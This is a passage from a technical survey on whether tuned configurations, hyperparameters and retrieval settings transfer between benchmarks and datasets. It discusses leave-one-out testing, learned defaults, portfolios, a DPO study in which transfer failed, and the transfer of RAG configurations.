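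One of the more careful transfer tests is in *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026), which studied programs that search for molecules likely to bind to a protein. It used three validation tasks, each with a different protein, and scored a program by the share of its 3,000 proposed molecules that met a set of criteria. For each protein, the researchers compared the best settings with settings chosen on the other two proteins. With the imported settings, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.63 for a program called Saturn, from 0.48 to 0.41 for ChemLlama, and from 0.19 to 0.14 for GenMol. Saturn therefore lost about 3% of its best score and GenMol about a quarter. But the researchers tried 120 combinations of settings for GenMol and only 16 for Saturn, so GenMol's best scores probably owe more to luck, which may have affected the comparison.

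### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

A builder with several benchmarks can choose the configuration with the best average score on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each benchmark has been left out once. This is called *leave-one-benchmark-out testing*. Averaging makes the choice depend less on any one benchmark's peculiarities.

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, used it to check the settings of a method for shrinking benchmarks. The method converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links any two questions whose embeddings are closer than a threshold. It then looks for the largest set of questions with no links between them. A configuration includes the embedding model, the distance measure, the threshold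 and the program that searches for the set. It does well if 66 language models rank in nearly the same order on the smaller set as on the full benchmark, as measured by Spearman's rho.

They had results for 290 configurations on four benchmarks: GPQA, IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH (advanced mathematics). In each round, they ranked the configurations by their average on three benchmarks and compared that ranking with the one on the fourth. They repeated this with a second measure, Kendall's W, which measures how closely the model rankings agree when the search program runs again with different random seeds. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings of configurations, in a version that allows for ties.

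| Benchmark left out | Configurations ranked by rho | Configurations ranked by W |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 0.757 | 0.677 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.714 | 0.689 |
| IFEval | 0.621 | 0.453 |
| GPQA | 0.603 | 0.592 |

Kjorvezir and colleagues conclude that the configuration rankings partially transfer, but the threshold setting could explain much of the agreement. The method kept about 231 questions on average at the mildest of the six thresholds and reached a mean rho of 0.978, compared with about 11 questions and 0.672 at the harshest. Keeping more questions helps on any benchmark. If the threshold alone decided which configurations did better, and their order within each threshold were random, tau would be about 0.84, higher than any tau in the table. So the agreement alone doesn't show that an embedding model or distance measure that does well on three benchmarks also does well on the fourth.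 Comparing only configurations with the same threshold would test that.

The configuration that Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend gives some evidence that settings other than the threshold also matter. It uses the second-mildest threshold, yet its two variants ranked between 5th and 16th of the 290 on three of the left-out benchmarks, ahead of most configurations with the mildest threshold. On GPQA, the variants ranked 36th and 37th. But Kjorvezir and colleagues chose this configuration by its average score on all four benchmarks, so none of them was truly held out. A stricter test would choose a new winner from three benchmarks in each round and report its regret on the fourth.

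It is also useful to compare the configuration with a default, in this case random subsets of the same size. These matched the full rankings slightly better than the recommended configuration on GPQA (0.980 against 0.975) and MMLU-Pro (0.992 against 0.985), and equally well on the other two benchmarks. The configuration worked well on every benchmark, but it preserved rankings no better than random sampling, so there was no gain to transfer. Its advantages are a reproducible subset and a better balance of question categories.

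### What has to be left out

The held-out benchmark must play no part in any choice. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which predicts models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on others, repeats all fitting and tuning without the models used for testing. However, it picks the best prediction method by its errors on those same models, and warns that this makes the reported errors optimistic. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) chooses configurations on the same datasets it reports, so it calls the scores descriptive and repeats the selection leaving out one dataset at a time.

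Testing whether knowledge about configurations carries over to new tasks requires holding out whole tasks, not just configurations. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize to unseen tasks* (2026) reports two analyses that try to predict which runs of a microscope-controlling agent will succeed. One holds out configurations but keeps the same tasks in the training and test data, so it tests predictions for new settings on familiar tasks. The other holds out whole tasks and removes task identities from the predictive model's inputs, so it tests predictions for new tasks.

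### Separate collections for development and testing

Researchers can also agree in advance on which tasks are for tuning and which are for testing. Benjamins, Graf and colleagues (2025) did this in *carps* for optimisers, the programs that search for good configurations. From a pool of 3,336 tasks, they selected a development set and a separate test set for each of four types of problem, with 20, 30, 50 and 9 tasks per set.

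For each type, they ran three different optimisers 20 times on every task and used the three average results as the task's coordinates in a three-dimensional space. They then chose a small set of tasks that minimises the *star discrepancy*, here the largest difference between the share of chosen tasks and the share of all tasks inside any box that starts at the corner of the space. The chosen set has about the same mix of results as the pool. They selected the test set in the same way from the remaining tasks.

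On the simplest type of problem, the optimisers' order sometimes differed between the two sets, but only where the difference in their average ranks wasn't statistically significant. The rankings agree partly because Benjamins and colleagues kept only set sizes at which they matched. The split protects against tuning an optimiser to particular tasks, but because both sets come from the same pool, it can't show how the optimiser would do on a new kind of task.

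### Can a few datasets stand in for many?

Testing on every dataset in a large collection takes a lot of compute, so Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for small subsets that preserve the ranking of models on the whole collection. One method, farthest-first selection, describes each dataset by numerical features and repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. In time-series classification, their best method needed only 5 of 112 datasets to reach a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking.

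The table shows the average correlation for groups of 2 to 20 datasets. The last two columns give the median number of datasets needed for a correlation of 0.90, counting only the selection methods that reached it. The cautious figure uses the lower end of the confidence interval.

| Field | Datasets | Random | Farthest-first | Needed on average | Needed, cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
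| Time series | 112 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 57 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15 | more than 20 |

The gain over random choice is small, and in recommender systems there is none, probably because the features used there are poor predictors of which models do well. Gusev and Zaytsev also report each method's results with the dataset features that worked best for it, which favours methods tested with several sets of features.

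A group that ranks models well overall may still not identify the best one. On the language tasks, random groups were better at finding the best model than farthest-first selection, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.64 compared with about 0.44. The reciprocal rank is 1 when the best model comes first and 1/2 when it comes second. For a builder who wants only one configuration, finding the best model matters more than ordering the rest.

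### Uncertainty with three or four benchmarks

A builder with four benchmarks of 1,000 items each has 4,000 items but only four examples of how the configuration does on a new benchmark. Neuhof and Benjamini show how much it matters which of these is counted, using 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects with 100 questions and 100 prompt wordings each. The models were clearly distinguishable when every combination of question and wording was a separate observation, but when each subject was one observation, many of the rankings overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

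One way to test transfer is to compute a confidence interval for the average gain across new benchmarks. Suppose a configuration tuned elsewhere beats the default by 6, 4, 1 and 5 points on four new benchmarks. The average gain is 4 points and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the standard error is 2.16/√4 = 1.08. With three degrees of freedom, the t-distribution multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. Without the fourth benchmark, the average is 3.7, the multiplier rises to 4.30, and the interval runs from −2.6 to 9.9. All three gains are positive, but they are too few to rule out an average gain of zero across similar benchmarks. The calculation also assumes that gains are roughly normal, and three numbers are too few to check that.

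Bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing a new sample with replacement from the observed results, is common for larger collections. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) resamples tasks and uses the same resampled tasks for both methods in each comparison. If the interval for the difference between the methods includes zero, their ranking depends on which tasks the benchmark happened to include. Simonyan and colleagues resample tasks and random seeds together, and Mahadik and colleagues also resample benchmarks.

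With three benchmarks, however, the bootstrap is misleading. One resample in 27 consists of the benchmark with the lowest gain repeated three times. That is more than 2.5% of resamples, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest gain to the highest, here from 1 to 6. It would exclude zero whenever all three gains had the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time if each gain is equally likely to be positive or negative.

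Resampling items within each benchmark shows how precise an average score is for a fixed set of tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to calculate intervals for average scores and for the difference between two models. These intervals don't include the variation between tasks that a new benchmark would add, so they don't test whether a configuration transfers.

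The regrets from leave-one-benchmark-out testing aren't independent, so they need careful interpretation. With four benchmarks, any two rounds share two of the three benchmarks used for selection. When there are so few benchmarks, it is best to report the regret for each one alongside any average.

### Benchmarks with a shared source or format

Benchmarks can also be too similar to test transfer properly. Suppose the question writers in the earlier example, who took most answers from abstracts, made a second benchmark. Short passages would do well on both, and the builder might wrongly conclude that short passages suit scientific questions in general. Similarly, a prompt that stops a model from writing its answer in the wrong format could raise scores by several points on every multiple-choice benchmark but make no difference when people read the answers.

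The *PMO-Dock* split separates validation and test tasks more strictly in some groups than in others. Two test tasks of the type described above use proteins that don't appear in that type's validation tasks. But in another group, all five tasks involve finding molecules that bind to the same site on the same protein, and differ only in which other site the molecules should avoid. Settings that transfer from that group's two validation tasks to its three test tasks might not work for another target. Agent harnesses have a similar problem, described in a later section, because their search and test tasks can share artifacts.

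This kind of similarity also makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. If the gains on n benchmarks have a correlation of r because of what the benchmarks share, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent benchmarks. Four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4. The t-interval doesn't correct for this, because a shared advantage raises all four gains together and doesn't increase the spread between them.

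If two benchmarks rank models similarly, that is a reason to look for shared features, but it doesn't prove a flaw, since both may measure the same ability well. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found high rank correlations among most mathematics benchmarks, but AIME 2024, a small set of competition problems, had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.62 to 0.71 with the others. The paper attributes these lower correlations to AIME 2024's difficulty, though noise from having few problems would also lower them.

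It is best to group benchmarks by source and format and to leave out a whole group at a time when tuning. A builder can also test a configuration that changes only the default's answer format. If this configuration improves on the default by nearly as much as the tuned one does on every benchmark, most of the transferred gain came from the format.

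## Do training hyperparameters transfer between datasets?

Settings chosen for their average results on many datasets usually work well on new ones, but it is much riskier to reuse settings tuned on a single dataset. In one study of language-model training, the best of nine configurations on one dataset was the worst on another, at the two largest model sizes.

### How much does tuning gain over a shared default?

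A *hyperparameter* is a setting that controls training, such as the learning rate. Most of the evidence on how hyperparameters transfer comes from tabular data, meaning tables with one row per case and one column per feature. Training on tables takes little compute, and researchers share their results on a public platform called OpenML. *HPO-B* (Pineda Arango, Wistuba and colleagues, 2021) collects 6.4 million of these results, covering 196 datasets. The collection has large gaps because it doesn't include every algorithm on every dataset. Researchers often fill such gaps with a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts a configuration's score from the scores of other configurations on the same dataset.

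Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, used surrogates to measure how much there is to gain from tuning. Write R_j(θ) for the expected error of configuration θ on dataset j. Their *learned default*, θ*, is the configuration with the lowest average (or median) error over all the datasets. The *tunability* of an algorithm on dataset j is then

R_j(θ*) − min R_j(θ),

where the minimum is over all configurations. This is the transfer regret from the previous section, with the shared default as the imported configuration. If the default has an error of 12% on some dataset and the best configuration there has 10%, the tunability is two points.

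Probst and colleagues define the tunability of a single hyperparameter in the same way, by changing only that one and leaving the rest at their defaults. Suppose that tuning the learning rate alone reduces the error from 12% to 10.5%, tuning the number of training steps alone reduces it to 11.5%, and tuning both together reduces it to 10%. The learning rate then accounts for 75% of the possible gain. The *joint gain* is the improvement from tuning both over tuning only the better of the two, which here is half a percentage point.

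Probst and colleagues applied these measures to six common algorithms on 38 two-class datasets, using 500,000 recorded experiments per algorithm. As with other measured regrets, selection inflation can make these gains from tuning look too large. But they chose each default partly using the same datasets, which makes the gains look smaller than they would be on new ones.

*TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark for tabular models, runs one default and a fixed set of 200 random configurations for nearly all its models. A researcher can therefore choose the best configuration on some datasets and look up its actual score on the others, without needing a surrogate.

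### Why a default from many datasets is safer

A simple model shows how much averaging over datasets helps. Take one hyperparameter, such as the logarithm of the learning rate, and let x_j be its best value on dataset j. Suppose the error rises around that value as a parabola, so that using x instead of x_j costs

(c/2)(x − x_j)²,

where c measures how sharply the error rises. If the best values vary between datasets with variance τ², a builder who copies the best value from one random dataset to another loses cτ² on average. A builder who uses the average of the best values from K datasets loses

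(cτ²/2)(1 + 1/K).

As the number of datasets grows, the loss approaches a minimum of cτ²/2. It is twice that minimum with one dataset, 25% above it with four, and about 3% above it with 38. The minimum is the tunability, the loss that the builder can recover only by tuning on the new dataset.

The model assumes that the error curve is equally steep on every dataset and that the new dataset comes from the same population as the old ones. If the population has two distinct groups, the average may suit neither group.

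### Portfolios

A *portfolio* is a short list of complementary configurations. The user tries them all on a new dataset and keeps the best, so each dataset needs only one good configuration on the list. In *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Pfisterer, van Rijn and colleagues (2018) build such lists from earlier results. For each dataset, they take the lowest error that any configuration on the list achieves, then search for the list that minimizes the average (or median) of these errors.

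Finding the best list exactly is impractical for large problems, so they mainly use a greedy method:

1. Start with the configuration that has the lowest average error.
2. Add the configuration that most reduces the portfolio's average error.
3. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Here is an invented example, with errors in percent:

| Configuration | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average |
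|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Q | 9 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| R | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The greedy method starts with P. Adding Q would reduce the average error to 12% and adding R would reduce it to 11%, so it adds R. Q and R together would reach 10%, but the greedy method misses this pair because it never removes P. Its advantage is that it produces an ordered list, so a builder with little computing time can try just the first few configurations.

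Pfisterer and colleagues tested the method on six algorithms with between 2 and 10 hyperparameters. It needed about a quarter as many model evaluations as random search or Bayesian optimisation to reach similar performance. Choosing from a short list also reduces selection inflation. By the formula for equally good configurations, choosing among 10 instead of 1,000 roughly halves it.

### Defaults tuned on 118 datasets and tested on 90 others

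In *Better by Default*, Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) ran the most thorough test of learned defaults. They developed RealMLP, an improved multilayer perceptron (a simple kind of neural network). They chose its design and default settings on 118 tabular datasets and tested it on 90 others. The test was demanding because the new datasets had up to 500,000 rows and 10,000 features, while the tuning datasets had at most about 48,000 rows and 561 features.

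The table shows the percentage by which each version reduced the error compared with an ordinary multilayer perceptron at its default settings. Negative numbers mean the error rose. The averages are geometric, so halving a small error counts about as much as halving a large one.

| Version | Classification, tuning datasets | Classification, new datasets | Regression, tuning datasets | Regression, new datasets |
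|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preprocessing | 1.5 | −0.7 | −1.6 | 4.3 |
| Also a tuned learning rate and no weight decay | 2.5 | −1.6 | −1.0 | 4.3 |
| Also numerical embeddings | 4.6 | −10.9 | −1.5 | 5.4 |
| RealMLP's architecture in place of these embeddings | 7.7 | 3.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Full RealMLP | 16.9 | 15.2 | 22.1 | 14.9 |

The full RealMLP kept about 90% of its error reduction on new classification datasets and about two thirds on new regression datasets. These figures include the effect of architectural changes, so they don't measure hyperparameter transfer alone. But all the changes came from experiments on the same 118 datasets, so any of them could have overfitted to that collection.

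The numerical embeddings, which turn each number in the table into several numbers before the network processes it, transferred badly. They modestly improved classification on the tuning datasets but made it much worse on the new ones. Holzmüller and colleagues think these embeddings need more tuning.

The paper also compares learned defaults with a separate random search of 50 configurations on each dataset. For RealMLP, the search's advantage was not much larger on the new datasets than on the tuning ones. For gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, the learned defaults roughly matched the search on the tuning datasets but fell behind it on the new ones.

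The learned defaults were still considerably better than the software's own defaults. Part of this gain may come from extra computation. XGBoost, one of the tree programs, builds 100 trees by default with a learning rate of 0.3, while the learned defaults use 1,000 trees and a learning rate of 0.08 or 0.05.

The separate search used a single validation set per split, which makes overtuning more likely than with cross-validation. The learned defaults may therefore look somewhat better in this comparison than they would against a more careful search.

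The choice of tuning datasets matters too. On the new classification datasets, XGBoost did better with the defaults from Probst and colleagues than with those from Holzmüller and colleagues, who suggest that Probst and colleagues' datasets may have been more like the new ones. But the Probst defaults also use deeper trees and more than four times as many.

A default can also depend on the metric used to choose it. RealMLP uses *label smoothing*, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class. Removing it raised the classification error on the tuning datasets by 1.8%. But label smoothing worsened RealMLP's AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks the cases.

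Finally, Holzmüller and colleagues ran RealMLP and three tree programs with their learned defaults on each dataset and kept the one with the best validation score, in effect using a portfolio of algorithms. This was faster on average than searching 50 configurations of a single algorithm, and about as accurate as the best of those searches.

### Preset values against 1.8 million hours of computing

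A study of solubility prediction compares preset hyperparameters with a search that used far more computation. Meng and colleagues had tuned two neural networks, ChemProp and AttentiveFP, to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water. One round of calculations for ChemProp alone took about two weeks on a cluster with 4,800 graphics processors, or more than 1.8 million processor-hours.

Tetko, van Deursen and Godin (2024), in *Be aware of overfitting by hyperparameter optimization!*, repeated the work with preset hyperparameters that came from ten datasets in an earlier project. Training three kinds of network typically took about 100 processor-hours per dataset. They estimate that their whole study needed about 10,000 times less computation than the original.

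The table gives the prediction errors on the cleaned datasets, in units of the base-10 logarithm of solubility. An error of 0.6 corresponds to a factor of about four in solubility. The error measure gives less weight to repeated records of the same molecule.

| Dataset | Records, approximate | ChemProp, tuned | ChemProp, preset | AttentiveFP, tuned | AttentiveFP, preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
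| ESOL | 1,100 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| AQUA | 1,300 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| PHYSP | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| OCHEM | 4,200 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| AQSOL | 8,700 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| CHEMBL | 30,000 | 0.81 | 0.72 | not run | 0.78 |

The preset values had the lower error in seven comparisons, tied in three and had the higher error in one. On the original, uncleaned data, tuning did better in six comparisons, the preset values did better in five, and one was a tie. Tetko and colleagues count only one of the six as a significant advantage for tuning, but three of the other gaps were also larger than the reported uncertainties. For ChemProp on OCHEM, the error was 0.55 with tuning and 0.63 with the preset values.

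Duplicate records may explain some of these gaps, because a test is too easy when the same molecule is also in the training data. On OCHEM, the gap disappeared after cleaning. On a separate dataset of more than 60,000 measurements, duplicates reduced ChemProp's error from 0.41 to 0.36 with the same preset values.

Tetko and colleagues suggest that the compute-intensive search may have overfitted. Their results are stronger evidence that the search helped little than that it did harm, because the two teams used different software for ChemProp and split the data differently. Meng and colleagues also averaged the predictions of eight models, which should have improved their results. Testing whether tuning itself did harm would require running both sets of hyperparameters with the same code and splits.

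The preset values had an important advantage over values imported arbitrarily, because they came from ten datasets of related chemical problems. The parabola model predicts that most of the benefit of averaging arises when the datasets are related in this way.

### A language-model study where transfer failed

Mahadik and colleagues found much worse transfer in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They studied the learning rate and the hyperparameter β, which sets the balance between fitting the pairs and staying close to the model's earlier behaviour.

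They trained five sizes of the Qwen3 language model, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained every size with the same nine configurations, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added more configurations, for a total of 10 to 18 per size.

They then tested the models on eleven benchmarks. Four were *chat* benchmarks, in which another language model judged the quality of the answers. The other seven were *static* benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions, with fixed scoring rules. To combine benchmarks with different scales, they expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average across configurations, then averaged the results.

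The test of transfer between datasets repeated the nine shared configurations with a second set of preference pairs. The first set, Dolci, had about 259,000 training pairs, and the second, UltraFeedback, had 60,000. The table gives the best learning rate, in millionths, followed by β. Regret is 0 for the best of the nine configurations on the new dataset and 1 for the worst.

| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
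|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the 8B and 14B model sizes, the best configuration on each dataset was the worst on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, the best configuration from one dataset would come last on the other only one time in nine. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although each configuration was trained only once.

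Part of the reason may be the size of the datasets. Both experiments processed 128 pairs per training step and went through the data once, which took about 2,031 steps on Dolci but only 469 on UltraFeedback. A run with fewer steps may need larger steps to change the model by the same amount. The study can't separate this effect from that of the pairs' content, but repeating the experiment with 60,000 random pairs from Dolci would help.

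A bad configuration can hurt performance considerably. For the 4B model on Dolci, the best and worst configurations differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, which rates models from head-to-head comparisons, so the best would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. DPO had improved the model by only 176 points in total, and the worst configurations left it rated lower than before DPO.

### The best settings depend on the model and the benchmarks

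The next table shows the best configuration on Dolci for each group of benchmarks the researchers averaged. It includes the extra configurations for each size, so some winners differ from those in the previous table.

| Model size | All eleven benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
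| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 |

Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the best learning rate was higher for the 1.7B model than for the 0.6B model, then fell with each larger model. But at 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks was ten times the best one for the chat benchmarks. Several of the best learning rates were at the edge of the tested range, so the true best values may be outside it.

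The chat benchmarks mostly ranked the configurations similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, depending on model size. For the static benchmarks, the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27. The static benchmarks test different abilities, so these low correlations don't make them bad benchmarks, but adding or removing one can change which configuration wins.

Mahadik and colleagues measured this by resampling the benchmarks with replacement and choosing a winner again from the nine shared configurations. An average resample of eleven benchmarks includes only about seven different ones. With all eleven, the original winner won again in 48% to 71% of resamples, depending on model size. With only the chat benchmarks, it won again in 52% to 94%. Choosing at random would pick it 11% of the time. At every size, the winner was less stable on the static benchmarks than on the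 chat benchmarks. These percentages don't include noise from training, which would make the choice even less certain.

Configurations also transferred unreliably between model sizes, and the difference in size did not predict how well they transferred. The best shared configuration at 0.6B was also the best at 1.7B, but it was nearly the worst at 4B. At 8B, its regret was only 0.29.

Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using a configuration from another model or preference dataset as the starting point for a small search on the target, rather than as a default, and tuning the learning rate and β together. The search can use short runs. About 30% of the way through training on Dolci, the ranking of configurations correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. At the 4B model size, the configuration that led at that point also finished best.

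Another shortcut that takes little compute is to pick the configuration with the lowest *validation loss*, the training objective measured on held-out preference pairs. This worked badly, with an average regret of 0.53 across the eleven benchmarks, so a builder can't rely on validation loss to check whether an imported configuration suits the target.

The study has only one pair of preference datasets, so it can't show how common such reversals are. It is still a useful contrast with the tabular results because each DPO configuration came from one dataset, while RealMLP's defaults came from 118 and the solubility values from ten.

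### What predicts whether a setting will transfer?

In the parabola model, regret depends on how far the best value moves and how sharply the error rises around it, so a setting with a flat optimum can transfer well even if its best value moves. Distance matters more because its effect is squared. If doubling the learning rate from its best value raises the error by half a point, quadrupling it raises the error by two points and multiplying it by eight raises it by 4.5. The parabola is only an approximation, and it can be badly wrong when a high learning rate makes training unstable.

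A builder can check for a flat optimum by testing values on either side of the best one. If halving and doubling a setting make little difference on several datasets, its exact value probably won't matter much on another. The check is weaker with only one dataset, because performance on others may be more sensitive to the setting.

Some hyperparameters need much more careful tuning than others. Holzmüller and colleagues changed one part of RealMLP at a time on the tuning datasets, retuning the learning rate after each change. Replacing the activation function, which transforms each neuron's output, with the common alternative ReLU raised the error by less than 1%. Changing β₂, which controls how long the size of earlier updates influences training, from 0.95 to its usual 0.999 raised the error by 2% in classification and 23% in regression.

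β₂ had a smaller effect when *weight decay*, which keeps the network's weights small, was lower. So someone who copies RealMLP's weight decay but keeps the usual β₂ could do worse than someone who copies neither. Copying a whole configuration is safer than copying single values.

In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) propose a formal test of which hyperparameters can be left at their defaults. They define the *tuning risk* of a hyperparameter as the performance lost by keeping it at its default instead of tuning it, and use a non-inferiority test to check whether the default is worse by more than an acceptable margin. On 59 datasets, some hyperparameters passed the test, and in some cases the default did better than a value found by a short search.

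That can happen because a short search on noisy scores often picks the wrong value. In the parabola model, if the chosen value varies from one search to another, its variance adds to the squared distance, and the average regret becomes

(c/2)(distance² + variance).

Here, distance is the gap between the average chosen value and the best value on the new dataset. Using more items or repeated splits from the first dataset reduces the variance, but it doesn't bring the first dataset's best value closer to the new dataset's.

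Small datasets make this noise worse. Tetko and colleagues note that many chemical datasets have between a few hundred and 1,000 molecules, and that results on them vary strongly between splits. They recommend repeating the comparison over many splits, and suggest combining several good configurations when none is clearly best.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in an environment such as a game, has a similar problem with random seeds. Suppose a builder compares 30 equally good configurations, each with three seeds, and the errors are independent and roughly normal. The winner's average score will be too high by about 1.2 times the standard deviation between seeds (2.04/√3). Before testing the winner in a new environment, the builder can rerun it in the original one with new seeds to get a score without this inflation.

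## Do retrieval settings and prompts transfer between datasets?

The choice of language model to write the answers matters most in a retrieval system. This choice can carry over well between datasets, but a change of scoring rule can reverse it. The best values for finer settings vary more between datasets, though these settings usually affect the score less. There is more evidence about whether prompts transfer to other models than to other datasets.

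### What a builder can tune

Retrieval-augmented generation starts before anyone asks a question. A program cuts the documents into passages, called *chunks*, and an *embedding model* turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and finds the chunks with the most similar numbers. It may also search for matching words, and a reranker may re-sort the results. Finally, a language model called the *generator* reads the top chunks and writes the answer. The builder has to choose:

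- the size of the chunks and how much they overlap
- the embedding model, and whether to search by meaning, by keywords or both
- the number of chunks to retrieve
- the reranker, if any
- the generator
- the prompt, which tells the generator how to use the chunks and how to answer

### Predicting scores in another field of chemistry

The three fields that Orlova and colleagues studied were oxazolidinone antibiotics, chelate metal complexes and nanozymes, which are nanoparticles that act like enzymes. After scoring all 648 configurations in each field on six metrics, they trained models to predict the scores from the settings. They measured the fit by

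R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the true scores).

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for predicting the average score for every configuration, and negative for anything worse. Within a single field, R² was between 0.84 and 0.99. The table shows the results when a model trained on one field predicted scores in another.

| Trained on → tested on | Document recall | Fact recall | Document rank | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
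|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal complexes → nanozymes | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Metal complexes → antibiotics | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Antibiotics → metal complexes | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Antibiotics → nanozymes | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Nanozymes → metal complexes | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
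| Nanozymes → antibiotics | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −0.47 | −1.69 | −0.69 |

Document recall and fact recall transferred best. Document recall is the share of relevant papers that the system retrieves, and fact recall is the share of the reference answer's statements that the generated answer supports. Document rank is higher when the system puts a relevant paper near the top. The last three metrics, which compare the wording or meaning of the generated answer with the reference, transferred worst.

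Adding some results from the new field helped a lot. With nanozymes as the new field, adding about 65 runs (10% of the grid) to the training data raised R² above 0.8 on all six metrics, whichever of the other two fields supplied the rest. Those runs take about 32 hours, compared with 324 for the full grid.

### Why a good fit may not find the winner

A builder choosing a configuration to import needs to know which one will score highest in the new field, and R² doesn't measure that. Suppose the true scores there have a standard deviation of 10 points. If every prediction is 15 points too high, R² is 1 − 225/100 = −1.25, but the predicted order is perfect, so the builder still picks the right configuration. An R² of 0.92 leaves a typical error of 10 × √0.08 = 2.8 points, which is accurate enough to reject bad configurations but not to choose among top configurations whose scores are a point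 apart.

A few runs in the new field are enough to correct an error that is the same for every configuration, so some of the benefit of the extra 65 runs may come from this correction. Orlova and colleagues also don't report how well a model trained on those 65 runs alone performs, so it is unclear how much the runs from the other field contributed.

The models could also fail within a single field. When Orlova and colleagues held out all configurations that retrieved a particular number of chunks by semantic search, R² for document recall fell to 0.34 for antibiotics, −2.30 for metal complexes and −3.52 for nanozymes. A builder therefore can't rely on such a model to predict results for values that nobody has tried.

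Orlova and colleagues have published the scores of all 648 configurations in all three fields, so the transfer regret could be measured directly without new runs.

### Candidates chosen with the target field's own results

Orlova and colleagues used their models to search a larger space of 61,152 configurations. In the hardest test, models trained only on antibiotics and metal complexes chose configurations for nanozymes. The paper describes this as transfer with no data from the target field, but although the training used no such data, the selection did. According to Appendix H, the researchers restricted the candidates to the five best configurations from the target field's own grid search, or the ten best if too few candidates qualified.

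The wording is unclear about whether these configurations were the pool of candidates or a standard that a candidate's predicted score had to beat. The second is more likely, because the chosen configurations combine more different values than a complete grid of 648 could contain. Either way, someone had to run the grid in the target field first. A builder entering a new field wouldn't have those results, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can choose settings without them.

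The two configurations chosen for nanozymes in this way had the same fact recall as the reference configurations from the grid, and their document recall was equal in one case and 0.021 higher in the other. When 10% or 20% of the target field's results were added to the training data, document recall was lower than the reference in six of seven tests, by up to 0.042. Changes in ROUGE-L ranged from −0.136 to +0.116. With only 50 questions per field, the smaller differences could easily be noise.

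All nine configurations used the same reranker and generator, even though rerankers had lowered scores on average in two of the three fields. A component's average effect is therefore a poor guide to whether the best configurations include it.

### The same generator wins until the metric changes

Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran 162 configurations on five datasets. The configurations were every combination of three chunk sizes, two overlaps, three embedding models, three settings for the number of chunks and three generators of similar size. The researchers chose configurations on development questions and scored them on separate test questions.

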